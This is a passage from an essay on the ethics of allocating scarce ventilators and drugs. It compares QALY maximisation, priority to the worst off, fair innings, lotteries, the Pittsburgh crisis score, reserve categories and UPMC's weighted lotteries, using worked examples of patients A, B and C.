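- X gives Alice 45 years, but she will be blind.
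- Y gives Beth 60 years, but she will be blind.
- Z gives Beth 35 years in full health. Beth strongly prefers this to Y.

If X and Y are the only options, Y seems better, because the two women would end up in the same condition and Beth would gain 15 more years. If the options are Y and Z, Z is better for Beth and no worse for Alice. If the options are X and Z, Z's only advantage is that Beth would not be disabled, so avoiding disability discrimination means choosing X. These preferences form a cycle, with Y above X, Z above Y and X above Z. Someone who held them would pay a penny to move from X to Y, another to move to Z and another to move back to X, and would end up with X again and three pennies less.

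One possible solution is to give the treatment to whoever could gain the most years and let that person choose its form, but software with this rule would make a patient's survival depend on whether the pharmacy stocked a drug that nobody wanted. When all three options exist, Beth has the right to treatment and chooses Z. Beckstead and Ord imagine that a doctor is about to inject her when the vial for treatment Y falls off a table and breaks. Nobody was going to use Y, but without it Alice could gain the most years, so the doctor has to stop and treat Alice instead.

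Lotteries do not help, because the same circularity reappears in the probabilities. Beckstead and Ord think disability discrimination and circular preferences are the most acceptable of the bad results, and conclude that it is far from clear that health services should stop maximising QALYs.

A follower of Harris would deny that Y is better than X, because Alice and Beth each have a life to lose and 15 extra years do not entitle Beth to priority. Beckstead and Ord answer that this view requires a coin toss however large the difference in years, which they find absurd. The blog post *Are QALYs Discriminatory?* (2009) gives a harder case for Harris. Since he wants to save as many people as possible, he has to prefer giving two 90-year-olds one more month each to giving a teenager several decades. Harris allows that a few hours or days may not be worth having, but he leaves that judgement to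 the patient, and many 90-year-olds would want the month.

It is unclear how Harris would allocate the ventilator. He says that the first duty in a disaster is to save as many lives as possible, which points to B, but also that allocation should show no preference between people, which points to drawing lots. He would probably object to the question first, since he thinks a society should look for lifesaving money in its whole national budget before accepting that it has to choose. An optimiser takes the number of ventilators as given, so it leaves out the option of funding more.

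Some laws already restrict quality scores. *A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness* cites the US Inflation Reduction Act, which bars the federal agency that runs Medicare from evaluating medicines in a way that treats extending an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person's life as less valuable. A similar rule for ventilators would raise C's expected benefit from 7.2 to 12, but A would still come first with 22.5, so the rule would not save C.

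The remaining dispute is about indirect discrimination. *Cost-Effectiveness and the Distinction Between Quantitative and Qualitative Disability Discrimination* defines this as disadvantaging a group out of proportion to the benefits for others, without directly singling the group out. A rule based only on survival chances could meet this definition if disabled patients tend to have worse chances. Whether it does depends on how many extra lives the rule would have to save to justify the disadvantage.

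*Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes an allegation that two British hospitals steered children with Down syndrome away from heart surgery. About half of children born with the syndrome have heart defects, many of which surgeons can correct, and the paper regards refusing such surgery because of the disability as discrimination. Transplants are harder because only about a third of the children who need a new heart receive one, so a hospital that follows a rule of equal access must still decide which children go without.

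### Priority to the worst off

The priority view holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Parfit (1997) introduces it with Thomas Nagel's example of a parent who can help only one of two children. One child would gain more, but the other is worse off, and Nagel thinks helping the worse-off child is more urgent. A utilitarian would decide by the size of the benefit alone, while the priority view also considers how badly off the recipient is.

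Parfit distinguishes the priority view from a belief in equality. Someone who values equality for its own sake has to accept that bringing everyone down to the level of the worst off makes an outcome better in one way. On the priority view, making A and B as badly off as C would not be better in any way. The view also differs from the point that money does more for the poor. Even if an extra year of life gave A and C the same happiness, C's year would count for more.

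The designer still has to decide whether "badly off" means badly off now or over a lifetime. Cleveland State University's *Distributing Scarce Resources*, a teaching text, illustrates prioritarian justice with emergency departments, which treat the most urgent patients first. Urgency cannot rank three patients who will all die without treatment. Persad and colleagues also reject ranking by urgency when a shortage is permanent, because giving a liver to the patient who is sickest today ignores someone whose liver disease is progressing and who may be worse off next year, when there may be no liver to offer. Over a lifetime, C is clearly the worst off, but g leaves open how much that should count.

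The priority view has a problem with risk, even when only one person is involved. Suppose a 25-year-old will die without treatment. One drug is certain to let her live to 50. Another has a 50% chance of letting her live to 81 and otherwise does nothing. The second offers 28 more years on average and the first offers 25, so she chooses the second. A program that maximises the square root of years lived would give her the first, because √50 is about 7.07 and the average of √25 and √81 is 7. It would override her choice because it gives extra weight to the outcome in which she is worse off, although nobody else's interests are at stake. Otsuka and Voorhoeve made an objection of this kind in 2009, and *Another Defence of the Priority View* discusses it. McCarthy notes that early discussions of the view mostly left risk out. He defends its core idea but argues that the view fails on ethical and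 conceptual grounds.

The score with g avoids this problem. Each patient's weight depends only on years already lived, so it affects all of that patient's options equally and never changes which one is best for them. However, it also counts A's forty-fifth extra year as much as the first. The exact score described earlier, which compares a concave function with and without treatment, lets later years count for less. On the same quality-adjusted figures, it moves the ventilator from A to C at an exponent of about 1.3 instead of 1.64. Two designers who agree on the priority view and even on the exponent could therefore still save different patients.

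Maximin is the extreme form of giving priority to the worse off, because it considers only the worst-off person. Its best-known source is the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their place in it. He thought they would protect themselves against the worst position and would accept inequalities only if these benefited the least advantaged. The argument from self-interest for maximising QALYs uses nearly the same thought experiment. A person who cares about the average outcome would give the ventilator to A, while a person whose greatest fear is being C and dying after the equivalent of 15 healthy years would give it to C.

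That caution becomes harder to defend as C's prospects get worse. If her chance of survival fell to 1%, her expected gain would be 0.2 years and A's would still be 22.5, but maximin would still give her the ventilator. The score with g would do the same only if g were above about 6.8. Persad and colleagues report that Rawls thought strict priority suitable for the principles governing basic rights, opportunities and income, but not for distributing specific resources. An engineer who programs a hospital to follow maximin is therefore apparently using Rawls's principle for a purpose he did not intend. His distinction makes sense because a tax system can raise the income of the least advantaged year after year, while the ventilator decision is made once and A cannot be compensated for losing it.

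### Enough years and fair innings

On a sufficiency view, helping someone who has less than enough matters greatly, and differences between people above that threshold matter little or not at all. The view is attractive because a shortage of necessities seems more serious than inequality between the comfortable and the rich. Persad and colleagues illustrate priority to the worst off with Franklin Roosevelt's line that the test of progress is whether "we provide enough for those who have too little", but his wording fits sufficiency at least as well.

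Who lives then depends on the threshold. Successful treatment would bring A's total to 75 quality-adjusted years, B's to 80 and C's to 27. The table compares a version of the rule that maximises the expected number of people lifted to the threshold with one that maximises the expected years of shortfall removed.

| Years that count as enough | Recipient if the rule counts people | Recipient if the rule counts years of shortfall |
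|---|---|---|
| 25 | C | C |
| 40 | A | C |
| 70 | B | A |

Counting people is harsh on C at thresholds of 40 and 70 years. She has had the least, but her claim counts for nothing because treatment cannot bring her up to the threshold. Counting years of shortfall gives her claim weight. She gets the ventilator at 40 years, but at 70 A has more shortfall that treatment could remove. A defender could choose the threshold on independent grounds, such as how long a person needs to live to grow up, work and raise children. But people who accept this idea could still disagree about whether that takes 40 years or 70.

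The fair innings argument uses a normal lifespan as its threshold. Williams, who had defended the QALY against Harris, later proposed allocating treatment according to how far short of a normal lifespan people would fall without it. If a normal lifespan is 70 healthy years, C would fall 55 years short, A 40 and B 10, so C would come first. If the program used age instead of healthy years and C were 35, A would have the strongest claim.

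On the fair innings view, B, who would gain 18 expected years, has a weaker complaint about dying than A or C, because B has already had most of the lifespan everyone hopes for. Harris and others call age preferences discrimination. Harris objects that QALYs always give a reason to prefer medicine for infants to medicine for the old, since the young have more years to gain. Fair innings instead favours the young because they have had fewer years so far. A score that combines expected life-years with g uses both reasons, so age counts against B twice.

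Persad and colleagues answer that age differs from race or sex because everyone who is 65 was once 25, so a rule that favours 25-year-olds can treat everyone alike over a lifetime. They add that a prudent person planning a whole life would assign more lifesaving care to the early years, to improve the chance of reaching old age. The argument works best for a rule that stays in force for a lifetime. If a hospital introduces an age preference during a pandemic and withdraws it afterwards, B gets lower priority at 60 without having had higher priority at 25.

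National guidelines disagree about whether younger patients should get priority. *Systemising triage* (Meier, 2022) compared triage documents from the COVID-19 pandemic. The Australian and New Zealand intensive care society gave younger patients priority when clinical priority was similar, and Canadian and Pakistani guidelines had similar provisions. The Belgian and Spanish documents explicitly rejected the idea, the Spanish one on the grounds that it violated equal human dignity. The Swiss guidelines combined age cut-offs for intensive care with a measure of frailty, and denied a bed to anyone over 85 who was at least moderately frail.

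### Equal chances

Taurek, in *Should the Numbers Count?*, denied that a rescuer has to save the greater number. In his example, one person needs a whole dose of a drug to survive, while five others each need a fifth of it. Pomona College's *Do Numbers Count?* (2021) explains that Taurek thinks it permissible to save either the five or the one. He would toss a coin, which gives each of the six a 50% chance. For ventilators, the equivalent would be one patient who needs ten days on the machine and five who need two days each.

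Taurek reasons that each person loses only their own life. Nobody suffers five deaths, so no single loss is five times as great as that of David, Taurek's name for the one person weighed against the five. *A New Taurek Problem* observes that Taurek would toss the coin even between one life and five hundred, which would save about 250 people on average when the rescuer could have saved 500.

*Ethical heuristics for pandemic allocation of ventilators across hospitals* cites two replies. Parfit argued that saving the larger number is itself a way of treating people equally: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Frances Kamm pointed out that someone who tosses a coin between one person and any number of others acts as if only one person stood on each side. The additional people then make no difference to what happens, which is hard to reconcile with respecting them.

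Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, also examined the steps of Taurek's argument using a smaller case.

1. If Y had to choose between saving his own arm and saving the life of a stranger, X, he would be permitted to save his arm.
2. What other people ought to do must be the same as what Y ought to do.
3. So it cannot be true that other people ought to save X's life and not Y's arm.

Parfit asks whether some difference between Y and everyone else would undermine the second step. A hospital plainly does differ from Y, who may give special weight to his own arm because it is his, while a public service has no personal stake in the case. People's permission to favour themselves is therefore a poor guide for allocation software, whether or not Taurek is right about private rescuers.

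The hospital can save at most one person whether it chooses A, B or C, so the numbers are equal and only the probabilities differ. Someone who accepts that numbers count could still see a case for a lottery. But over 100 such decisions, choosing the patient with the best chance would save 90 people, while an equal lottery would save about 67. A lottery weighted by survival chance would save only four more than the equal lottery. Lawlor, in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, takes the middle position that numbers matter but that this does not mean one must always save the greater number. In practice this favours lotteries when the difference is small. Of the guidelines Meier compared, only the Canadian one recommended a lottery, and only between patients with similar prognoses.

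### Responsibility for one's illness

Luck egalitarians hold that inequalities are unjust when they come from bad luck and may be acceptable when they come from people's own choices. This gives C a further claim, since she did nothing to cause her childhood illness. It could also count against A if he is on the ward because he refused a free vaccine that would have prevented the disease. If the rule is to maximise expected life-years, discounting A's 22.5 years by more than 20% for responsibility would put him below B, who has 18, and B would get the ventilator.

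The argument for a discount is that it is fair to B. If B took every precaution and A did not, it seems wrong for B to die because of A's choice. The argument is much less appealing when the penalty is death, which people do not usually deserve for a missed appointment or a bad habit. Holding people fully responsible for their choices would also mean leaving a reckless driver at the roadside without help.

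The facts are also hard to establish. Doctors would have to determine whether the vaccine would have worked and whether A had the time, money and information to get it. Persad and colleagues warn that inquiries into people's lifestyles could be intrusive and demeaning. There would be no time for such inquiries during a shortage, so software might rely on whatever the medical record contained. Because smoking is easier to find in a record than dangerous sports, patients with equally risky pasts could get different scores.

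Luck egalitarians can reply that their theory identifies who should bear a burden but does not require that burden to be the loss of a ventilator. A government could tax cigarettes and spend the revenue on intensive care, so that smokers pay beforehand. It could also consider patients' responsibility for their illness only to break ties. The American Medical Association's code excludes responsibility altogether, but language models often consider it when people ask them to choose.

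Persad and colleagues accept that past conduct can earn someone priority in a few cases. Former organ donors, for example, have made a serious sacrifice, so they have some claim to priority if they later need an organ. This rewards people for what they gave to others, without asking who is to blame for being ill. It can also lead to broader judgements of merit. Persad and colleagues recall the committees that allocated dialysis in Seattle in the 1960s, which favoured parents and churchgoers.

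### The complete lives system

Each of these theories captures something the others miss, so Persad and colleagues propose a system that combines several principles. They begin with eight simple principles in four classes. They call a principle "insufficient" if it leaves out something morally relevant, but it can still be part of a larger system. They call it "flawed" if it brings in something irrelevant, and any system that includes it will then have the same flaw. The last column applies each principle to the ventilator.

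| Class | Principle | Persad and colleagues' verdict | Who gets the ventilator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating people equally | Lottery | Include | Anyone |
| | First come, first served | Exclude | Whoever arrived first |
| Favouring the worst off | Sickest first | Exclude | A tie, since all would die |
| | Youngest first | Include | C, counting healthy years |
| Maximising benefit | Most lives | Include | B |
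| | Most life-years | Include | A |
| Social usefulness | Future usefulness | Include in some emergencies | Depends on their work |
| | Reward for past service | Include only for irreplaceable people who suffered serious losses | Depends on their past |

Persad and colleagues count allocation by order of arrival as flawed, although it looks neutral, because it helps people who are well informed, can travel quickly and have no job or children to keep them from queuing.

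The "complete lives system" combines giving priority to the youngest, saving the most life-years, saving the most lives and using lotteries. In a public health emergency, it also considers people's future usefulness. The aim is for as many people as possible to live through all the stages of a life. Priority is highest between about 15 and 40 and lower for infants and older people. The argument for ranking infants below adolescents is that adolescents have received years of education and care that an early death would waste, and have formed plans that need a full life to complete. A poor adolescent gets the same priority as a rich one, because priority depends on the investment that people of that age are entitled to, regardless of what they actually received.

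A, at 30, would get high priority. C has had less life, but the 20 years she could gain would not complete it, so her prognosis counts against her. B gets less priority for age but has by far the best chance of survival. The system does not specify how to weigh B's extra 0.4 chance of survival against A's youth.

Critics argue that the preference for people aged 15 to 40 discriminates unfairly against children, who have had the fewest years of life. If having lived less gives someone a stronger claim, a two-year-old's claim is stronger than a 20-year-old's, and the greater investment already made in the 20-year-old does not obviously outweigh it. Critics also argue that the system is too vague to give useful guidance in central cases, where its principles conflict.

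Persad and colleagues prefer to balance the principles rather than rank them strictly. They cite the economist Amartya Sen's remark that justice does not determine how much more a deprived person should get, "merely that he should receive more". They also call the system a framework, "not an algorithm". That is reasonable for a committee of doctors who can discuss each case, but a programmer implementing the system has to supply the missing weights, and two faithful implementations could give the ventilator to different patients.

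### When social injustice should change the rule

Suppose C's childhood illness came from damp housing in a neglected district. She is then less likely than B to survive partly because of social injustice, and under a rule that saves the most lives, that injustice becomes a reason to let her die. In *The role of social justice in triage revisited*, Holzer, Biller-Andorno and Baumann (2024) ask when a hospital should accept more deaths to avoid this.

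They argue that common compromises hide the conflict instead of removing it. One compromise is to forbid triage rules from making inequality worse. But disadvantaged groups tend to have poorer health, so any rule that relies on survival chances will break that constraint. Another, which they take from the bioethicist Lynette Reid, is to ignore small differences in survival chances, so that only a large gap, such as 10% versus 90%, would decide who gets priority. If a program treated all chances above 0.4 as equal, A, B and C would enter a lottery. If it put 0.9 in a higher band, B would win outright and C would be no better off.

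A correction factor for disadvantage is more direct. C needs a factor above 1.5 to rank ahead of B on survival, and each decision to choose C over B results in 0.3 more deaths on average. Holzer and colleagues discuss two critics, Vogelstein and Krishnamurthi, who think social justice cannot justify even a policy with 1,001 deaths instead of 1,000. They argue that people should not lose their lives to correct an injustice they did not cause, and B is not responsible for C's damp house.

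Holzer and colleagues reply that neglecting injustice also shortens lives and damages trust, and that these effects build up over repeated decisions. They find it implausible that an increase in deaths is always worse than an increase in injustice. Their model borrows from threshold deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they have good consequences, unless those consequences are good enough. In their model, saving the most lives comes first in a moderately unjust society or an acute emergency. Social justice may come first in a deeply unjust society, or when a shortage lasts for months and the immediate danger has passed.

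The threshold here separates two aims, not people who have enough from people who do not. But it has the same practical weakness, because Holzer and colleagues do not say where it lies and acknowledge that threshold deontology may not help locate it. They also say that each aim may gain importance gradually. In that case, their model is hard to distinguish from the balancing they criticise. It would amount to a correction factor that rises with injustice and falls with the severity of the emergency, much as Echenique and colleagues blend two measures of welfare according to how bad conditions are.

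An abrupt threshold would be easier to program, but it would produce stranger results. If the program switched from saving the most lives to social justice on the first of the month, B would live if admitted on the 31st and die if admitted a day later, even with the same lungs and the same competing patients. Either version needs a measure of how unjust a society is and evidence about what triage itself adds to the injustice. Holzer and colleagues call for research on whether triage during COVID-19 widened the gaps between groups. If it did not, repeated harm to a group would be a weak reason to prefer C, and the case for her would have to rest on what she herself has already lost.

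## Scoring rules for crises and the data behind them

The people who write triage rules have to turn these disagreements into numbers before an emergency. Many use a point system, which ranks patients by a total score that combines several aims. The University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021), a detailed example, aims to save as many lives as possible and give people equitable access to intensive care. Hospitals may use it only when they have run out of capacity, or soon will, and cannot transfer patients elsewhere.

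### The Pittsburgh priority score

A triage team adds up the points for each patient, and patients with the lowest totals come first.

| What the team assesses | Points |
|---|---|
| Risk of dying in hospital: under 25% | 1 |
| Risk of dying in hospital: 25–49% | 2 |
| Risk of dying in hospital: 50–75% | 3 |
| Risk of dying in hospital: over 75% | 4 |
| Likely to die of an end-stage condition within a year, even after surviving the acute illness | add 4 |
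| Frontline essential worker | subtract 1 |
| Home in a highly disadvantaged neighbourhood | subtract 1 |

When two patients have the same total, the younger one comes first if the age difference is "significant". Otherwise, the team chooses between them at random.

The deduction for essential workers covers bus drivers, cleaners, farm workers and grocery clerks as well as nurses, because they all accept a higher risk of infection to keep society running. For the neighbourhood deduction, the team enters the patient's address into an online calculator for the Area Deprivation Index, which combines 17 measures of conditions such as poverty, education, employment and housing. Addresses in the three most deprived of its ten levels qualify. The framework uses neighbourhoods because there is no time to assess each person's disadvantages during triage, and because American law and politics are obstacles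 to using race.

Suppose a 52-year-old bus driver has a 60% risk of dying in hospital, has no end-stage condition and lives in a neighbourhood at level 9. He gets 3 points for risk and loses one for his job and one for his address, for a total of 1. A retired teacher of 70 from a prosperous suburb has a 20% risk and also scores 1. The driver gets the ventilator if the team thinks 18 years is a significant age difference. The framework's only example of such a difference is a 45-year-old and an 85-year-old, so another team might decide that 18 years is too small and draw lots. Without the deductions, the driver would score 3 and the teacher, with the lower score, would get the ventilator. Choosing the driver lowers the chance that the ventilator saves a life from 80% to 40%.

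The amount of survival sacrificed for equity under the framework depends on where patients fall within the bands. A patient from a disadvantaged neighbourhood with a 49% risk of death scores 1 and ties with someone whose risk is 1%. If the risk rises to 50%, the same patient scores 2 and ranks below someone whose risk is 24%. The deduction therefore offsets a gap of 48 percentage points in the first comparison but not a gap of 26 in the second. A fairness weight that multiplied each patient's chance of survival would at least make the same proportional adjustment in both.

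The framework deliberately ignores quality of life and long-term life expectancy. A patient who would live three more years ranks equally with one who would live thirty, because counting the difference would penalise people whose lives are shorter because of disability or social inequality. But the four points added for a life expectancy of under a year can give the ventilator to the patient who would be expected to benefit less. Suppose one patient has a 90% chance of leaving hospital and would then live nine months, and another has a 20% chance and would then live two years. The first scores 5 and the second scores 4, so the second gets the ventilator because the lower score has priority. Treating the first would save more lives on average (0.9 against 0.2) and more years of life (about 0.7 against 0.4).

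Of the three patients in the previous section, A would score 3, B would score 1 and C would score 2, so B would come first. If C's neighbourhood qualified for the deduction, she would tie with B, and if she were also 35, she would win the tie on age. A would come last because the framework does not count the 45 years he could gain.

A triage officer makes the decision, rather than the patients' own doctors. The officer is usually a specialist in critical care or emergency medicine, and works with a nurse and an administrator if the hospital can spare them. The officer may apply only the principles in the framework. The team tries to finish its first assessment within 90 minutes. At least twice a day, hospital leaders and triage officers decide which scores qualify for intensive care, based on the free beds and the patients they expect over the next few days.

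Hospitals may also merge the scores into three colour groups, with 1 to 3 in the top group. The bus driver and the teacher would then both be in the top group even without his deductions, although their risks of death differ by 40 percentage points. The University of Pittsburgh defends grouping by arguing that nobody has tested the score extensively, so small differences should not decide who lives. It also considers raw scores reasonable and leaves the choice to each hospital.

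The team reassesses patients already on ventilators and, if others are waiting, may withdraw treatment from someone who has deteriorated substantially. An independent committee of at least three people hears appeals against withdrawal. A patient who never got a ventilator can appeal only by claiming that the team miscalculated the score or misapplied a tie-breaker. Patients cannot use either kind of appeal to challenge the framework, although an outside team periodically checks the results for unintended disparities.

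### Turning written rules into programs

Other authorities combine the same considerations differently. In *Simulating crisis triage*, Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) programmed several North American rules to compare them on the same patients. Most of these rules rely on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), a severity score from 0 to 24 that adds up the dysfunction of six organ systems. The table shows the main features of five of these rules as programmed.

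| Rule | Main basis of the ranking | Priority for certain workers | Tie-breakers, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York (2015) | SOFA score or its trend | None | Lottery |
| Maryland (2019) | SOFA score, its trend and severe chronic illness | None | Age, lottery |
| Saskatchewan (2020) | SOFA score of 7 or less first | Health workers, in ties only | Pregnancy, occupation, age, lottery |
| California (2020) | SOFA score and chronic illness | No triage for 3 days, then 4 points, later 2 | Lottery |
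| Pittsburgh (2020–21) | SOFA score, severe chronic illness and neighbourhood | 1 point | Age, lottery |

An intensive care nurse could get four points in California, enough to cancel the penalty for a severe chronic illness. She would get one in Pittsburgh and none in Maryland. Aquino and colleagues reviewed guidelines for intensive care triage during the COVID-19 pandemic and found little guidance on how to reconcile competing criteria. A point system reconciles them by giving each criterion a number of points, which somebody has to choose.

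Walsh and colleagues used the records of 2,365 adults who were on ventilators in one New York City health system in the spring of 2020. Because all of them received a ventilator, the records show who could survive with one. The simulation limits the system to its pre-pandemic supply of 263 ventilators. Rationing starts when demand passes 250 and continues until there has been a surplus for two days in a row. At ten each morning, the program ranks the patients, assigns the free ventilators and, where the rule requires it, takes ventilators away. It counts everyone who goes without as dead, though the team also tested versions in which only 70% or 90% of those who had actually survived would die. The team ran each rule 10,000 times, along with an improved version of New York's rule, a simple lottery and first come, first served.

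The paper describes the method and leaves the survival results for a separate publication, so it does not show which of the eight rules saves the most lives. It does show that the written rules leave many decisions to the programmer. Walsh and colleagues turned Pittsburgh's "significant" difference in age into four age bands, so a 60-year-old takes priority over a 61-year-old, while a 41-year-old and a 59-year-old draw lots. The Pittsburgh document gives a score range of 1 to 8, but a low-risk patient with both deductions scores −1. The team allowed scores below 1. Another programmer might have set 1 as the minimum, and the deductions would then not have helped patients in the lowest risk band. Maryland's rule did not specify how often to reassess patients after the fifth day, so the team chose every two days. They could not program some criteria, such as New York's catch-all exclusion for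 any other condition that causes near-immediate death.

The forthcoming results will also be limited by their data, which come from one health system in the first wave, and by the simulation's daily steps, which are coarser than events on a real ward. The team modelled Pittsburgh's rule with SOFA scores and lists of chronic illnesses because it could not reproduce the mortality estimates that replaced them in 2021. The simulation therefore cannot directly test the current Pittsburgh framework.

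Earlier simulations did report outcomes, and their results raise doubts about rules that rely on SOFA. *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline*, a 2023 study by Walsh's group, applied New York's rule to 674 patients. Nearly a quarter of them lost a ventilator or never got one during a simulated 15-day crisis. Of those patients, 44.4% would have survived with a ventilator, compared with 34.8% of the newly intubated patients who received a reallocated one. Reallocating ventilators may therefore have increased deaths, although it was meant to save lives.

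*Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* (2024) compared five protocols on 3,707 admissions, with one ventilator for every two patients. Ranking by age band saved about 29 lives and 3,400 years of life per thousand patients. New York's protocol saved about 13 lives and 416 years, and Maryland's about 9 lives and 420 years. The same rule did better on both measures here, whereas in the case of A and B, saving the most lives and saving the most years favoured different patients. This is probably because older patients with COVID-19 were less likely to survive and also had fewer years left. In an emergency that mainly killed young adults, the two aims could easily conflict again.

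Nobody has shown that using a formal score is better than leaving decisions to clinicians. In March 2026 the American Society of Critical Care Medicine published *Guidelines for the Allocation of Critical Care Resources to Adults* (Nates, Sicoutris and Jayaprakash, 2026). After a systematic search, the 21-person panel found insufficient evidence to recommend for or against a formal triage tool.

### Setting some of the supply aside

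Changing a point system affects the whole ranking. If health workers come first in the only ranking a hospital has, a severe shortage could leave no ventilators for anyone else. In *Fair Allocation of Vaccines, Ventilators and Antiviral Treatments*, Pathak, Sönmez and colleagues (2020) propose dividing the supply into categories, each with its own order of priority. Sönmez later argued in *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) that New York and Minnesota could have set aside some ventilators for a favoured group without changing everyone's score. For instance, a 10% reserve for health workers would leave the other 90% open to all.

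As in the example of the two districts, the result can depend on the order in which a hospital fills the categories. Suppose a hospital has six ventilators, reserves two of them for people from disadvantaged neighbourhoods, and ranks ten patients from 1 to 10 by their chance of survival. Patients 2, 5, 7 and 8 come from such neighbourhoods.

| Method | Who gets a ventilator | From disadvantaged neighbourhoods |
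|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 2 |
| Reserved ventilators filled first | 2 and 5, then 1, 3, 4, 6 | 2 |
| Open ventilators filled first | 1, 2, 3, 4, then 5 and 7 | 3 |

If the hospital fills the reserved ventilators first, they go to two patients who would have got one anyway, so the reserve changes nothing. If it fills them last, patient 7 gets a ventilator instead of patient 6. A health authority could therefore announce that it was reserving a third of its ventilators for disadvantaged patients, yet help none of them because one line of code fills the reserved ventilators first.

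In Pathak and colleagues' theory, each category has a cutoff, which is the rank of the last patient to get a ventilator from it. When the open ventilators are allocated first, the cutoffs are 4 for the open category and 7 for the reserved one. Patient 6 can see from these cutoffs that he missed out because he was not among the top four and did not qualify for the reserve. An explanation based on a weighted sum would have to cover every term in the formula.

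Overlapping categories cause a further problem. Suppose one ventilator is reserved for health workers and another for people from disadvantaged neighbourhoods. A nurse from a disadvantaged neighbourhood qualifies for both, and a doctor from a wealthy one qualifies only as a health worker. If the program gives the nurse the health workers' ventilator, the doctor gets nothing, and the other ventilator stands idle unless the rules release it to the general pool. Giving the nurse the neighbourhood ventilator lets both patients have one. In *Efficient, Fair, and Incentive-Compatible Healthcare Rationing* (2021), Aziz and Brandl look for a method of handling such cases that respects the priorities within each category, uses as many units as possible, gives patients no incentive to misreport their eligibility and can be computed quickly.

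Somebody still has to make the difficult choices about how large each reserve should be and how to rank the people who qualify for it. But a committee can debate whether to set aside a tenth or a third of the ventilators without working out how a one-point deduction will affect hundreds of comparisons.

### Drawing lots with unequal chances

UPMC, Pittsburgh's main health system, used weighted lotteries to allocate scarce COVID-19 drugs. The University of Pittsburgh's *Model Hospital Policy for Fair Allocation of Scarce Medications to Treat COVID-19* (2020) applied only in emergencies declared by a regional authority. Pennsylvania wrote step-by-step instructions for such a lottery, and the State of Wisconsin's *Example of Weighted Lottery Policy for Fair Allocation of Medications* later reprinted them for Wisconsin hospitals.

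The first lottery distributed the antiviral drug remdesivir from May to July 2020. White, in *Mitigating Inequities with a Weighted Lottery to Allocate Scarce COVID-19 Medications*, gives the baseline chance as the number of treatment courses divided by the number of patients expected before the next supply. According to McCreary (2024), in *Design and Implementation of a Weighted Lottery*, the lottery raised the chances of essential workers and of people from disadvantaged areas by 25% each, and halved the chances of patients who were more likely than not to die within a year from underlying conditions. If the baseline was 40%, a bus driver had a 50% chance and a patient near the end of life had a 20% chance. The Pittsburgh ventilator score adds four points for a similar prognosis, which would usually leave such a patient with no chance during a severe shortage.

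When supply is limited, raising some patients' chances of treatment means lowering other patients' chances. If there are 40 courses for 100 patients, and half of the patients get a chance 25% higher than the rest, a lottery with chances of 40% and 50% would use 45 courses on average. The lower chance has to fall from 40% to about 36% for the supply to last.

Staff who knew only the patients' weighting factors ran the draw every day in front of a witness. Patients who lost did not enter again the next day, because the calculation had already spread the supply over two to three weeks of expected arrivals.

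According to Healio (2021), there were 55 courses for 93 eligible patients. Medical Xpress (2021) reports that the prioritised groups made up 56% of the patients and received 61% of the courses. A 25% advantage should give them about 61%, since 0.56 × 1.25 / (0.56 × 1.25 + 0.44) ≈ 0.61. But with 55 courses, the difference between 56% and 61% is only about three patients, and an unweighted draw could easily have produced it by chance.

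A much larger lottery began in December 2021, when UPMC received 450 doses of an antibody treatment that protected people with weak immune systems. McCreary, Essien and colleagues (2023), in *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody*, describe how UPMC searched its records for everyone who qualified. It rejected first come, first served and referral by doctors, since both favour people who already have good access to care. More than 200,000 people were potentially eligible, so UPMC limited the first draw to the 10,834 with the most severe immune problems. People from disadvantaged neighbourhoods had two entries and everyone else had one.

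| | Share of eligible people | Share of offers | Share of people treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged neighbourhood | 16.6% | 29.1% | 28.8% |
| Black | 7.1% | 9.1% | 2.4% |
| White | 90.7% | 89.3% | 94.4% |

The double entry greatly increased the share of offers that went to disadvantaged neighbourhoods. Its effect by race was smaller because fewer than half of the eligible Black patients lived in those neighbourhoods. Pennsylvania's guidelines did not allow the lottery to consider race directly. Of the 450 people chosen, only 125 received the drug, while 181 declined, 86 did not respond to repeated calls and 46 turned out to be ineligible at the time.

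Three of the 41 Black patients offered treatment received it, compared with 118 of the 402 White patients. An unweighted lottery would have made about 32 offers to Black patients on average, so the weighting added about nine. At the observed rate of uptake, nine more offers would have meant less than one more Black patient treated. UPMC had already arranged transport, plain-language explanations, 22 treatment centres and home injections in some areas. A higher weight would have produced more offers to Black patients, but the larger loss came between offer and treatment, which the lottery could not affect.

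### When the severity score is wrong

The Pittsburgh framework used SOFA before its revision. The University of Pittsburgh now states that SOFA predicts deaths from COVID-19 poorly and is miscalibrated for Black patients, citing a 2021 study by Ashana and colleagues of racial differences in mortality prediction. More generally, existing scores overestimate the mortality of Black patients compared with White patients. The framework suggests using LAPS2 instead, a score that appears to be more accurate and better calibrated for racial minorities, but it also states that the best instrument remains uncertain.

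Miscalibrated predictions can change who gets a ventilator. Suppose, with invented figures, that 22% of Black patients with a predicted 30% risk of death actually die. The Pittsburgh bands give each of them 2 points. A White patient with a correctly predicted risk of 22% gets 1 point and therefore the ventilator, although the two patients are equally likely to survive. A White patient with a correctly predicted risk of 24% would also get priority, even though the Black patient is more likely to survive, so the error would reduce the number of lives saved as well as being unfair. In both cases the error comes from the prediction rather than the rule's weights, and correcting it would serve both of the framework's goals.

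Missing measurements can cause similar errors. As in earlier simulations, Walsh and colleagues counted a missing component of the SOFA score as normal, and they say that hospitals do the same. Suppose a patient arrives with failing kidneys on a day when the laboratory is too busy to run her blood test. Her score is 7 when it should be 10. Two days later the result comes back and her score rises to 10, so she seems to have deteriorated even though her condition hasn't changed. Under a rule that follows trends in the score, as New York's does, she could lose her ventilator because the test was late.

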